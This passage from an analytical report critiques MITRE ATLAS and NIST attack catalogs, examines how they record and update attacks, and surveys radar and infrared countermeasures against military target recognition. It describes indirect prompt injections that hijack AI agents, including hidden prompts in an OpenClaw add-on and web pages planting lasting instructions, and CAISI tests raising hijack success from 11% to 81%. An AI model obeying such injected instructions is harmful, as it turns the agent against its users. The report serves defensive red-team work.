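The public record can also make attacks look more threatening than they are. To test this, Raff and colleagues examined examples that people had described as real-world attacks. They counted an example as one only if it happened outside academia, against an organization that didn't want it, and was carried out by someone who meant harm.

The researchers started with the ATLAS case studies. They dropped those without a detailed outside reference and those, like Tay, in which people had fooled the model by hand. They then added well-known cases and papers from elsewhere, which gave them eight examples. They identified six ways in which such examples fall short:

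| Shortcoming | Examples |
|---|---|
| The attacker could reach the same goal more easily | A printed sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition |
| The attack would not give a real attacker what they want | The hat; the copied translation service; Proofpoint; a sound that fools speaker verification |
| Ordinary measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it | The Shanghai tax fraud; speaker verification |
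| Academics used curated data and ignored the rest of the system | The hat; the translation service; speaker verification |
| Academics attacked a realistic or working system without malice | The translation service |
| Outsiders reported the flaw to its owner, and nobody confirmed a malicious attack | Cylance; Proofpoint; Clearview AI |

Only one example had none of these shortcomings. In 2011 Google presented evidence that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, which Microsoft denied. But Raff and colleagues note that neither side needed machine learning for this. That leaves the Shanghai fraud as the only clear case of criminals fooling a model for gain, and the researchers think fingerprints or in-person registration could have prevented much of it.

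Some of the six shortcomings matter much more to a red team than others. If an attacker has an easier route, the team should test that route first. But the lack of a confirmed malicious attack on Cylance's product is weak evidence that one would fail.

The rules Raff and colleagues used to choose examples also explain part of the gap they found. They report finding no poisoning attack by someone without inside knowledge of the model, and suggest that such attacks may be too difficult. Tay and VirusTotal are the obvious candidates, but the researchers explicitly excluded Tay, and VirusTotal would have failed their test because MITRE cites no outside reference for it.

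One of their predictions now looks wrong. They argued that stealing a model made little sense because building one would usually be easier. Copying a translation service with more than 100 languages, for instance, would require repeating the Berkeley attack over 5,000 times. If Anthropic's account is right, three Chinese companies have since found it worthwhile to copy Claude in this way.

Raff and colleagues' main advice is that most companies shouldn't pay for robust models, which resist attacks but tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Their argument rests on a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that attacks have no special effect on the robust one, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of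 training, the robust model is then worthwhile if

z < A × p

If a company's model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the company should accept a loss of up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for a robust model, which would have to be at least 94.05% accurate. If attacks were really five times as common, the company should accept a loss of up to 4.75 points. An incomplete record makes it hard to know how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues also acknowledge that an error caused by an attacker can do far more harm than an ordinary one, which would favor the robust model even if attacks were rare.

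They make an exception for governments, whose adversaries include other states that have enormous resources and can try many kinds of attack at once. They make similar exceptions for banks and for companies whose models are built into other firms' products. For governments and their suppliers, they recommend listing the models in use and the plausible attacks on each, strengthening the models at highest risk, and changing the procedures around them. They consider robust models most useful where an attacker can take the deployed software apart, which would include software in a captured drone.

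Two of the three researchers worked at the military contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, which could profit from the exception, but the reasoning is sound. A state can afford attacks that would never be profitable for a criminal, and it may care more about hiding one missile launcher than a fraudster cares about any single payment. However, this reasoning is the only support for the exception, because none of the eight examples involves one state attacking another's model.

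### Comparing the catalogs with other lists

Other researchers have looked for attacks that the catalogs lack. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, started with the 15 case studies then in ATLAS. They searched the AI Incident Database for the word "attack", limiting the search to 2018–2022, and found 60 incidents after removing duplicates. They also added 14 academic papers. They read the descriptions and matched the steps to techniques in ATLAS and ATT&CK. Only 13 of the 60 incidents contained a technique they could match, and merging similar reports left eight.

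They conclude that ATLAS was missing 32 attack scenarios, but their tables list only 22: the eight incidents and the 14 papers. Many of these are doubtful:

- One is the theft of $50 million in cryptocurrency from an investment fund called the DAO, which involved no machine learning model.
- In two others, AI was the weapon or the tool: a drone in Libya that may have attacked soldiers without human control, and a cloned voice used in a $35 million bank fraud.
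- Two more describe propaganda networks that used fake or hijacked accounts.
- Two are reports of the same research, in which the Chinese company Tencent tested Tesla's Autopilot.
- The Berkeley attack on translation services was already in ATLAS.
- One of the papers introduced Parseval networks, which are a defense.

This leaves two of the eight incidents, the Tesla research and a case in which poachers got past the high-tech security of a South African game park and killed four rhinos. The poaching case would be a useful addition if the poachers deceived a model, but they may have just avoided the cameras.

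Tidjon and Khomh described every attack using techniques that ATLAS or ATT&CK already listed, so their study could find missing cases but not missing techniques. Their keyword search would also have overlooked any report that described a system as "tricked" or "bypassed" without calling it an attack.

Three years later, both researchers took part in a larger comparison, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from the literature. The team used a language model to extract attacks from about 300 papers sampled at random from 4,820 search results. Eight of the 12 incidents, including the DAO theft, are the same as before. The other four concern language models, and most involve prompt injection.

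Foundjem and colleagues say that ATLAS lacked several threats, including theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces and leakage of memorized training data. But ATLAS already had techniques for extracting a model and for leaking data from a language model, so these are better described as missing cases or variants. A stronger candidate for a missing technique is a newer attack in which the attacker has a model compare two inputs and uses its preferences to improve the next attempt. The researchers also label attacks with identifiers that don't follow ATLAS's format, such as EXF-T1041, which makes their claims hard to check against the catalog.

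The most useful comparison for finding missing methods comes from Kiribuchi and colleagues, whose Japanese guide matches each attack to entries in both catalogs. They found five attacks that ATLAS lacked:

- **Attribute inference:** working out a sensitive fact about someone in the training data.
- **Property inference:** learning something about the training data as a whole. This might reveal, for example, that an army had trained its classifier mostly on desert images.
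- **Prompt stealing:** recovering the prompt behind a model's output.
- **Adversarial fine-tuning:** giving a model further training that weakens its safeguards.
- **Rowhammer:** accessing computer memory so rapidly that nearby bits flip, which can expose or corrupt a model stored there.

The NIST catalog lacked adversarial fine-tuning and code injection, in which an attacker gets an AI system to run malicious code. ATLAS has grown a lot since then, so it may have filled some of these gaps.

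All these comparisons can find an attack missing from one public list only if it appears in another public source. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many attacks two lists have both missed. If one list has 60 attacks, another has 40, and 10 appear on both, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 10, or 240. But this assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to appear on the other. ATLAS and the AI Incident Database both depend on attacks becoming public, so a secret attack would be missing from both and the estimate would be too low.

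### Reporting bias and the purpose of a catalog

MITRE acknowledges this kind of bias in ATT&CK. It warns on its page about hacking groups that the techniques listed for each group are only a subset, drawn from open-source reporting. It also cautions analysts in its threat intelligence training that published reports tend to favor novel techniques and whatever the reporting company could see. Both warnings should apply at least as strongly to ATLAS, which has far fewer incidents and includes attacks that may leave no trace on a computer.

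One defense of the catalogs is that they list possible methods, so they can be useful without showing how common each method is. A technique can enter ATLAS after a single incident, exercise or academic experiment. In the invented example, 1,000 camouflage attacks would have about a 22% chance of producing at least one recorded incident, but one published experiment could be enough to get the method listed.

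This reply is largely right if a red team uses a catalog to check that it hasn't forgotten a general method. The comparisons partly support it, because most of the missing attacks they revealed were new examples of listed techniques or fairly specialized methods.

The reply is much weaker if the team uses the maturity labels to decide what to test first, as Cunningham and Dotter recommend. A technique counts as "realized" only after an attack has passed all four steps. In the invented example, the attack on face checks would be "realized", while the equally common camouflage attack would probably be only "feasible" or "demonstrated", so a team that tested only realized techniques would skip it. The team would do better to treat the "realized" label as good evidence that an attack happens and a missing label as very weak evidence that it doesn't, especially for attacks that the victim would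 struggle to notice.

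## How quickly the catalogs take up new attacks

Some attacks are missing from the catalogs only because MITRE and NIST haven't added them yet. A red team may never think of testing a method that is missing from the catalog. If the catalog includes the method but lacks recent cases, the team may test it too late or not at all.

### ATLAS releases since 2021

MITRE's own files give the number of case studies at four points:

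| Release | Case studies | Added per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 13 | – |
| October 2021 | 15 | 0.5 |
| September 2025 | 33 | 0.4 |
| July 2026 | 68 | 3.5 |

The first count comes from the launch notes (MITRE, 2021), the second from the October 2021 notes (MITRE, 2021), and the later ones from MITRE's September 2025 notes and July 2026 data file. ATLAS grew about nine times as fast in the ten months to July 2026 as in the four years before. Its list of methods also grew, from 47 techniques and sub-techniques at launch to 112 in September 2025.

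For most of this time MITRE updated ATLAS irregularly. It published 18 sets of notes between June 2021 and October 2025, an average of one every three months, with a seven-month gap in 2024. No case study in the data file has a creation date between October 30, 2023 and March 14, 2025. MITRE was choosing new cases for a 2024 release, so some may have appeared before their recorded dates, but this was still a slow period.

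MITRE doesn't add new cases every month, despite the monthly releases that Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026. Based on the cases' creation dates, it added none in April or May 2026, six in June and five in July.

For the 35 cases MITRE has added since September 2025, the median gap between the attack and the creation of its record is eight to ten months, depending on how one treats a case for which MITRE gives only the year. About a third were recorded roughly a year or more after the attack. Four of the five cases from July 2026 describe attacks that were at least ten months old. MITRE seems to be working through a backlog, so the jump from 33 cases to 68 doesn't mean that the number of attacks has doubled.

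By a rough count, 30 of the 35 concern language models or agents built on them. The others include two attacks on face checks and the extraction of image models from the Google Photos app. None of them involved putting an altered object in front of a camera, so faster updates have so far done little to help a team that wants to know how an enemy might fool a drone.

All these lags are approximate because some dates in MITRE's file are wrong or misleading. The file gives February 2022 as the creation date for two cases that MITRE had announced in October 2021. It gives the same date for the compromise of the PyTorch software library, which happened almost eleven months later. Another record covers research showing that an attacker could poison large web datasets by buying expired domains. MITRE dates this work to June 2024, which implies a lag of nine months, but the researchers posted their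 paper in February 2023, which makes the lag 25 months.

### OpenClaw in under two weeks

MITRE can move much faster when it wants to. Between January 25 and February 3, 2026, security researchers published four attacks on the AI assistant OpenClaw:

- One researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet and read the passwords and keys stored in them.
- The same researcher published an add-on with a hidden prompt that made the assistant run a command.
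- Another attack used a malicious link to take over the victim's computer within milliseconds of a click.
- In the fourth, a web page planted lasting instructions in the assistant, so an attacker could keep sending it new commands.

All four attacks were in ATLAS by February 6, three to twelve days after the dates in their records. On February 9, MITRE (2026) published a report that mapped the attacks to techniques and suggested countermeasures.

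The report announced seven new techniques, but MITRE's catalog already contained many of the others it needed. Five techniques in the report's table date from the September 2025 release, for which MITRE and the security firm Zenity developed a set of techniques for attacks on AI agents. The researchers had also described their methods publicly. MITRE would find it much harder to respond to an attack that used an unfamiliar method against a system it couldn't examine.

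The speed had some drawbacks. For three techniques, the report lists the countermeasures as still under investigation. It also gives the add-on's download count as more than 4,000 in an hour, a number the researcher had apparently inflated by exploiting a flaw. The ATLAS case study gives a more useful figure of 16 users who downloaded and ran the add-on in its first eight hours.

MITRE called the report the first in a series, but no second one seems to be public. The median of eight to ten months is therefore a better guide to the team's usual pace than OpenClaw, which shows how fast the team can work in an emergency.

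### NIST's two drafts and two editions

NIST revises its whole document at once, so its release history is much shorter:

| Date | Version |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Draft of an earlier taxonomy, NISTIR 8269 |
| March 2023 | Draft of NIST AI 100-2, with two authors |
| January 2024 | First full edition, with four authors |
| March 2025 | Second edition, with six authors |

When NIST released the second edition on March 24, 2025, about 14 months after the first, it said it planned to update the report annually. The next edition was due in March 2026, but in mid-November the NIST web page for the second edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, still showed no successor. The update appears to be nearly eight months late. The page also notes an error that NIST identified in June 2025 and intends to correct in a future version.

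Research hasn't slowed in the meantime. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev reported more than 11,354 papers from 2021 to July 2024, or about 260 a month. ATLAS gained nine case studies between its launch and July 2024.

The comparison exaggerates the backlog because many of those papers propose defenses or small variations on known attacks, and a catalog needs only one entry for a method that appears in 200 papers. Still, if just one paper in a hundred warranted its own entry, that would be more than 110 entries.

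### Lags for four attacks

The delay for a particular attack depends heavily on whether the catalog already has a category that fits it:

| Attack | First public description | ATLAS technique | ATLAS case study | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024 |
| Printed objects that fool face recognition | 2016 | May 2021 | October 2020 | By March 2025 |
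| Inputs that waste computing power | June 2020 | March 2026 | None | By March 2025 |
| Phishing pages with altered logos | December 2022 | May 2021 | September 2025 | By March 2025 |

In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attack reaches the model through a web page, email or file, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Eight months later, ATLAS had entries for both the technique and the Bing attack. Vassilev and colleagues included the technique in NIST's January 2024 edition, almost eleven months after Greshake's paper. These delays mattered because companies were already connecting chatbots to the web, and a team that took its tests from either catalog would have found no entry for the attack before it was added.

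Attacks that use printed objects have the longest history. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames in 2016, four years before the first version of ATLAS. MITRE's original set of cases included its own attack with a printed pattern, so ATLAS covered the general method from the beginning. The four-year lag is due more to when ATLAS started than to how fast its editors worked. NIST doesn't record when it added each category, so "by March 2025" is only the latest possible date.

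The third row concerns "sponge examples", inputs that make a model use as much energy and time as possible. Five years and nine months after the original paper appeared, ATLAS added a sub-technique that cites it. ATLAS already had a broader technique for running up a victim's computing costs, so the gap in coverage was smaller than the delay suggests.

ATLAS added the technique used in the phishing pages, Manual Modification, in May 2021. In this technique, an attacker alters an input by hand. The study of the 100 pages appeared in December 2022, but MITRE took 33 months to add the case to ATLAS. NIST described the case at least six months before ATLAS did, even though NIST publishes far less often.

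Attacks on radar recognition have no such dates, because neither catalog has an entry for them. A team testing radar software would get no more help from the July 2026 edition of ATLAS than from the first one. One could still argue that nothing is missing, since placing corner reflectors around a tank would fall under evasion in both catalogs.

### Late evidence and the maturity labels

Late updates matter most to teams that choose their tests by maturity label. In the OpenClaw report, MITRE suggests using maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". A label can serve as that proxy only if MITRE updates it soon after evidence appears.

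In April 2026, MITRE added deepfake-assisted phishing, in which criminals use a cloned voice or face to trick someone into sending money or revealing a password. The entry cites ten cases from the AI Incident Database, including a $25 million fraud at the engineering firm Arup and a voice clone of Italy's defense minister. The July 2026 file labels the technique only "feasible", but by MITRE's definitions it should probably be "realized" because criminals have used it in real incidents.

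The technique is probably labeled "feasible" because no ATLAS case study had been linked to it yet. It also arguably falls outside the definition of "realized", which requires an attack on an AI-enabled system, because these criminals deceived people. Either way, "feasible" is misleading, and a team that filtered out everything below "realized" would drop a method that has already cost companies tens of millions of dollars.

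Indirect prompt injection is harder to classify. MITRE still labels it "demonstrated", 33 months after adding it. The malware prototype that Check Point found seems to fit the definition of "realized", but its hidden message didn't work, and MITRE may reasonably be waiting for an attack that does. A team should still test its agents against the attack, since researchers have used it successfully on products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

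### New attacks in an old category

The best evidence on whether new attacks matter comes from NIST's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, CAISI staff measured how often indirect prompt injections could take over an AI agent.

The tests used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, Slack and banking environments. In each test, an agent working on a user's ordinary task comes across data that contains an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agents ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the most resistant models in earlier AgentDojo tests.

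CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model. They designed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and measured success on others they had held back. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know exactly how the victim uses the agent.

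A team that ran only the known attacks would have seriously overestimated the agent's security. The 11% attack and the 81% attack are both indirect prompt injections, a technique ATLAS had listed since October 2023. Even a fully up-to-date list of techniques would therefore not have helped close the gap. The testers needed time to adapt a known method to a particular model, so the result doesn't really support the conclusion that catalogs must add attacks faster.

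The size of the gap may also be unusual. CAISI chose a model that resisted the known attacks well, then designed new ones specifically for it. A model with weaker defenses might have failed both sets of tests, making the difference much smaller.

Repeated attempts can matter as much as new methods. CAISI took five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program or emailing out a login code, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked:

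1 − (1 − 0.57)²⁵ ≈ 1

The average stayed at 80% because the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. For example, four tasks that always worked eventually and one that never did would also average 80%. A red team should therefore report the results for each task, especially since sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's files count equally in the average.

The model in that experiment is now old, but the problem persists. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. A defense team with little access to its target could therefore practice on a well-protected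 public model first.

No comparable experiment seems to exist for radar or infrared recognition, but the same lesson probably applies, because the optimized corner reflectors fooled a radar model far more often than randomly arranged ones did. In the advice to red teams that it added to ATLAS in July 2026, MITRE also recommends that human testers develop attacks specific to the system and adapt to its defenses.

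### Stable names and checked evidence

Slow revision has advantages. Two teams that test the same system a year apart can compare results only if the terms still mean the same thing. Vassilev listed several uses for the index in NIST's 2025 edition, including precise references to attacks, products that check compliance, and university teaching. Replacing the categories every month would make all of these harder.

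Technique names in ATLAS are already somewhat inconsistent. In September 2025 MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The OpenClaw report lists a technique called "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application", but the name in the July 2026 data file is "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application". The plugin technique kept its identification number, AML.T0053, so MITRE's numbers can help readers match old and new names, but only if people cite them.

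Waiting a few months to add an attack also gives the vendor a chance to respond and other researchers a chance to repeat the attack. A catalog that adds an attack within days has to rely largely on the people who announced it, and Cylance and Proofpoint both disputed parts of the original claims about their products. However, MITRE's slow entries aren't always better checked. The Cylance record has been in ATLAS since December 2020 and is still misleading.

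ATT&CK offers a reasonable compromise. MITRE's *Version History* shows major releases every April and October, with smaller ones in between that typically correct errors without adding content. MITRE also keeps old versions online, so readers of an old test report can look up what its terms meant.

ATLAS could keep technique names fixed for six months while adding cases and updating labels every month. Either way, a red team can write the ATLAS release number in its test plan and check for new cases before each round of tests. These steps are especially important for military systems that stay in service for decades.

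## Countermeasures against automatic target recognition before deep learning

Slow updates explain why the catalogs lack some recent attacks, but not why they lack much older ones. For at least 40 years, military engineers have worried about enemies fooling automatic target recognition software, which finds and identifies military targets in sensor data.

In the survey *Automatic Target Recognition*, Bhanu (1986) wrote that research in the field had been going on for about 25 years. Developers had reported good results from algorithms that made no provision for countermeasures, but had tested them on very little data. In practice, the algorithms were only partly successful and raised many false alarms. Bhanu wanted test images to include decoys, burning objects, and targets that were cold or partly hidden.

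### Detect, separate, compare

From the 1970s to about 2010, most recognition systems worked in three steps:

1. **Detect:** search the whole image for spots that stand out, such as a bright echo on radar or a hot region in infrared.
2. **Separate:** work out where the object ends and the background begins.
3. **Compare:** match the object against stored images, called templates, or against measured features such as its length and shape.

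This order saved computing time. Dudgeon and Lacoss (1993) explain in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* that simple tests covered all the data and left only a few candidates for the tests that needed more computation. But later steps could not recover a target that the first step had missed.

Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, describe a radar version built at Lincoln Laboratory, a military research center run by MIT. Its detector compared each pixel with a ring of 80 cells around it, leaving a gap so that the ring wouldn't include parts of the same vehicle. A pixel counted as a possible target if

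(X − μ) / σ > K

X is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of brightness in the ring, and K is a threshold the designers choose.

In the second step, the software slid and rotated a vehicle-sized rectangle until it enclosed as much radar energy as possible. It then measured texture, such as how much of the echo came from a few very bright points. These points usually supply much of a vehicle's echo, while the echo from trees is more even. In the third step, the software compared the object with 72 templates for each type of vehicle, one for every five degrees of rotation. It rejected anything whose best match scored below 0.7.

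Other designs looked for parts, such as a turret or a gun, and checked whether they were in the right places. Dudgeon and Lacoss also list neural networks among the approaches of 1993, so these were not new when deep learning arrived. They took the variety of methods as a sign that nobody had found a satisfactory one.

### Where nets, reflectors, heat and decoys act

Each countermeasure interferes mainly with one or two of the steps:

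| Countermeasure | Main step affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage net | Detect | Weakens the echo or evens out the temperature, so the vehicle stands out less |
| Heat source | Detect, separate | Creates a false hot spot or changes the vehicle's apparent outline |
| Corner reflector | Detect, compare | Adds a bright point that attracts attention or spoils the match |
| Partial concealment | Separate, compare | Removes part of the shape that the software expects |
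| Decoy | Compare | Imitates a real target well enough for the software to accept it |

Under the detector's formula, two opposite methods can hide the same tank. Suppose the surrounding ground has a mean brightness of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and K is 5. A pixel must then exceed 10 + 5 × 2 = 20 to count as a possible target. A tank with a brightness of 25 stands out, but a net that cuts its brightness to 18 hides it.

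Alternatively, the crew could leave the tank bare and place corner reflectors around it. If four of the 80 cells in the ring rise to a brightness of 50, the mean becomes 12 and the standard deviation about 9, which puts the threshold at about 57, well above the tank's 25. The reflectors may themselves trigger detections, so the enemy would probably know that something was there.

Infrared software had a different weakness. Bhanu notes that vehicles are often hot in some places and cold in others, so a program that looks for one hot region may isolate only the engine. A fire or heater beside the vehicle could merge with the engine in the image, forming a shape that matches no stored shape.

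Partial concealment requires no special equipment. Delanoy (1993), in *Machine Intelligent Automatic Recognition of Critical Mobile Targets in Laser Radar Imagery*, expected mobile missile launchers to stand mostly along tree lines, perhaps partly behind foliage. If leaves cover half a launcher, its visible length and outline no longer match those of a whole one. Software that looks for separate parts can in principle handle this better if enough of them remain visible.

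Decoys can help even when the software or an analyst eventually rejects them, because each one takes time to check. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study by the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, gives a formula for an aircraft that has to interrupt its search to check each false detection:

effective search rate = A / (1 + A × φ × T)

A is the area the aircraft could search per hour without interruptions, φ is the number of false detections per square kilometer, and T is the time needed to check one. With the study's example values of 4,000 square kilometers an hour, one false detection per 100 square kilometers and three minutes per check, the effective rate falls to about 1,330 square kilometers an hour. If decoys double the false detections, it falls to 800.

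### Radar nets at Lincoln Laboratory

Novak and colleagues tested their radar system on images of 177 bare vehicles and 162 under realistically deployed radar camouflage. They also processed five square kilometers of target-free ground to count false alarms.

The system found every bare vehicle, but fewer of the camouflaged ones survived each step. The main version combined three radar channels, which differ in the orientation of the waves that the radar sends and receives. The team also tried a simpler version with one channel, set to produce the same number of false alarms:

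| After this step | False alarms per square km | Camouflaged vehicles left, three channels | Camouflaged vehicles left, one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 30 | 82% | 65% |
| Separate and check texture | 3 | 75% | 57% |
| Compare | 0.3 | 70% | 24% |

With three channels, most of the loss came in the first step, before the software tried to identify anything. The system correctly identified the type of 85% of the vehicles that passed all three steps, or about 60% of all the camouflaged vehicles.

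The same nets were much more effective against the one-channel radar, so a red team can't rate a net without knowing the sensor. Bhanu saw using several sensors as a partial answer to countermeasures, and the Lincoln results suggest that extra channels in a single sensor can help too.

The comparison with bare vehicles probably overstates the nets' effect. The researchers trained the system on the bare vehicles and set its thresholds to get perfect results on them. The system might have missed some of the camouflaged vehicles even without nets, because it had never seen those images. A fairer test would have included bare vehicles that were also new to the system.

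### MSTAR and its extended operating conditions

The radar images in the corner reflector study came from the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition program (MSTAR), sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the fall of 1995, a team took radar images of 18 vehicles from all sides at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. The vehicles were three T-72 tanks, three BMP-2 and three M2 infantry fighting vehicles, and nine others, including an M1 tank and an M35 truck. The public collection that most researchers use has ten vehicle types, mostly of Soviet design.

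In the standard test, the software is trained on images of vehicles taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and tested on images taken at 15 degrees. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2021) lists the most common versions of this test. In the version with ten vehicle types, researchers usually train and test on the same individual vehicles, so a program can do well without being able to recognize a T-72 it has never seen.

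The program's managers wanted software that could cope with more than this. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, describe changes meant to reflect a real battlefield:

- a different viewing angle, either up and down or relative to the aircraft's path;
- moving parts in new positions, such as a turned turret;
- different equipment on the vehicle;
- partial concealment, or echoes from a taller object that land on top of the vehicle in the image;
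- differences between vehicles of the same type.

An enemy could cause several of these on purpose, but all of them can also happen by accident. The categories don't include decoys or radar-absorbing nets. The public images didn't include partly hidden vehicles either, so outside researchers had to simulate concealment, for instance by deleting some of a vehicle's bright points.

Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, ran a harder test than the standard one. They made templates from ten of the 18 vehicles and tested the software on the other eight. Six of these were further examples of the T-72, BMP-2 and M2. The other two, a Humvee and an M35 truck, were types without a template, and the software was supposed to call them unknown. The researchers also tried a method of sharpening the images first:

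| Detail visible to the radar | Correct | Correct after sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 m | 84.1% | – |
| 1 m | 45.4% | 73.4% |

Accuracy fell by half when the radar's resolution was 1 meter instead of 0.3 meters. Again, the sensor affected accuracy at least as much as anything the vehicles' crews had done.

A small difference in equipment could affect whether the software recognized a T-72. One tank had fuel drums on the back, unlike the tank used for the templates. At the finest level of detail, the software labeled it unknown in 39 of 255 images, or 15%. The software had trouble with another T-72, which lacked side skirts, in only 4 of 251 images. Worrell, Parker and Bryant also found that some vehicles of the same type look significantly different on radar.

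A crew could cheaply add fuel drums to confuse the enemy, but the drums disguised the tank poorly. The software still recognized it in 85% of images, and sharpening cut the failures from 39 to 23. However, nobody had chosen the drums or their position to fool the software, so the result doesn't show how well a deliberate attempt would have worked.

### Independent tests reported in 2005

Dougherty's study has the clearest results under changed conditions. Independent testers ran several developers' programs on radar images that the developers had not seen. The images showed 12 types of target and 15 other vehicles from three downward angles, against different backgrounds. Some vehicles were partly hidden, and some had turned turrets or open hatches.

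Users of such a system can choose how cautious it should be. A more sensitive setting finds more targets but also makes more mistakes:

| | Setting that finds 90% of targets | Setting that finds 50% of targets |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from the background, per square km | 1 | 0.02 |
| Correct type, among targets found | 85% | 95% |
| Other objects labeled as targets | 50% | 10% |

At the sensitive setting, the error rate for other objects rose to 90% when the testers counted only vehicles about the size of a target. Software that mistakes nearly every ordinary truck for a military target would probably accept a decoy built to look like a tank. According to the study, most developers had not tested whether their software could reject other vehicles.

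The study also warned that camouflage and deception would make results worse, but gave no measurements. The published figures combine all the changes in viewing angle, equipment and concealment, so they don't show which change worsened the results most.

At the end of this period, Ratches (2011) wrote in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* that recognition performance was still "largely deficient" compared with military requirements, mainly because targets are hard to find in realistic surroundings.

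### Decoys in Kosovo

The best-known field evidence on decoys from this period comes from the 1999 Kosovo campaign, when NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days. The Yugoslavs set out dummy tanks and guns made of materials such as wood, plastic sheeting and old wheels, and hid many of their real vehicles among trees and buildings.

At the end of the campaign, the Pentagon published estimates of the equipment NATO had destroyed. NATO lowered them in September 1999 after an investigation that combined visits to the sites with cockpit video and other evidence. In May 2000, the magazine Newsweek reported much smaller numbers, which it attributed to an unpublished US Air Force survey of the wreckage:

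| | Pentagon claim, June 1999 | NATO assessment, September 1999 | Air Force survey, as reported by Newsweek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armored personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

The Pentagon and NATO stood by the September figures. A count of wrecks is a minimum, because the Yugoslavs could have towed damaged vehicles away before the inspectors arrived. NATO's count depended more on judgment, since investigators had to decide whether a hit on video had destroyed a real vehicle. The true losses were probably between the two counts.

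Decoys account for only part of the difference between the 120 tank losses claimed and the 14 confirmed. Two pilots may have claimed the same tank, or a bomb may have hit a vehicle that was already wrecked.

The decoys in Kosovo also deceived mainly people and sensors, not recognition software. Pilots often flew above 15,000 feet and looked for targets by eye or on small video screens, while analysts on the ground studied images from aircraft and satellites.

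Few weapons could have recognized a tank on their own. Dougherty's short list of earlier successes includes two cruise missiles that matched terrain or scenery to correct their navigation, the radar of the Apache Longbow helicopter, and methods for identifying other aircraft. The US Army sent Apaches to neighboring Albania, but they never flew a combat mission.

Even the more advanced research of the time kept people in charge. According to Novak and colleagues' 1997 article, seven analysts and a supervisor typically needed about half an hour to produce a target report. The system in their study was meant to let two analysts and a supervisor do it in five minutes. Software would suggest targets, and people would make the final decision. In *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, a review of ten years of US Army research, Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) likewise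 report that most of the work went into helping human observers.

### Missing from both catalogs

Neither catalog seems to cite any of this work. NIST's only line on radar and infrared images has no reference. None of the 68 ATLAS case studies involves recognition of military vehicles, although one ATLAS technique mentions decoys. NIST traces evasion to a paper from 1988, two years after Bhanu called for tests with decoys.

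Lack of access is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The articles by Bhanu, Novak and their colleagues are public, and so is Dougherty's study. Two of the seven members and consultants on Dougherty's panel worked at MITRE, which now runs ATLAS.

A better explanation is that the catalogs' authors come mostly from computer security and machine learning, and regard camouflage as a different subject. That distinction is hard to defend, because Lincoln Laboratory's software built its templates by averaging training images and took its thresholds from training data. A net that hides a vehicle from this software is therefore an evasion attack on a system that learns from data, though a much simpler system than a neural network.

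### What carries over to neural networks

One reason to use the old record as evidence is that armies still want to protect their tanks and make the enemy waste bombs, whatever software the enemy uses. Nets, reflectors and dummy vehicles are also still cheap and easy to get. Kosovo shows that an army under attack will use such methods on a large scale, and there is no comparable evidence for most attacks in the academic literature. Yu (2022), in *Automatic Target Recognition from an Engineering Perspective*, lists growing efforts to defeat recognition among the field's main problems.

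The physics of the sensors hasn't changed either. If a net absorbs most of a radar pulse, the image contains less information about the vehicle, and no software can fully restore the lost information. This argument is strongest for the detection step. The three-channel Lincoln system lost 18% of the camouflaged vehicles there, more than in the other two steps combined.

Old and new systems also both depend on their training data. Dudgeon and Lacoss wrote in 1993 that a neural network's performance on new data depends on how representative its training examples are. The T-72 with fuel drums is an early example of the same problem in a template system.

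The case against is that the software fails in different ways. The 1997 program measured the difference between an image and each template, pixel by pixel. If x is the image, t a template and δ a change to the image, the distance between image and template obeys

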